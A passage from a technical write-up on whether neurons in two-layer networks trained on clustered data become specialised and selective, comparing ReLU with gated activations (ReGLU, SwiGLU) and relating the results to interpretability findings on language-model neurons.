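| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 0.005 |

About 10% of the active ReLU neurons both specialised and fired mainly on their own cluster, compared with about 42% of the active ReGLU neurons. A neuron is active if it belongs to the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the network's total weight, where each neuron's contribution is the product of its input and output weights.

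A neuron with specialised weights isn't necessarily selective. In the theorem's setting with 25 clusters, a perfectly specialised neuron would get at most about 8% of its squared activation from its own cluster. Inputs in every other cluster vary just as much along its predictive direction, so about half of them activate it too. The trained networks had biases and their data had well-separated clusters, which let a neuron stay off for inputs from other clusters. A ReLU neuron has to use one weight vector both to detect the cluster and to measure the input along the predictive direction. Gating probably helps because the gate can do the first while the other factor does the second.

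The proportions also depend on the data. With 50 clusters whose predictive directions overlapped, 22% of active ReLU neurons specialised, and almost all of those fired mainly on their own cluster. In both experiments, most active ReLU neurons did not specialise, and the single-neuron theory does not explain what they do.

Abedsoltan and colleagues recount that interpretability researchers have also found both selective and unselective neurons in language models. Selective neurons respond mainly to one recognisable concept, while unselective neurons respond to several. They also describe more recent work arguing that a concept need not correspond to a single neuron. The cluster experiments show that selective neurons can emerge in a simple network even when the training data doesn't identify which cluster each input came from. The experiments don't measure how common such neurons are in language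 models, and the proof covers only the early training of a two-layer network on clusters with a known structure.
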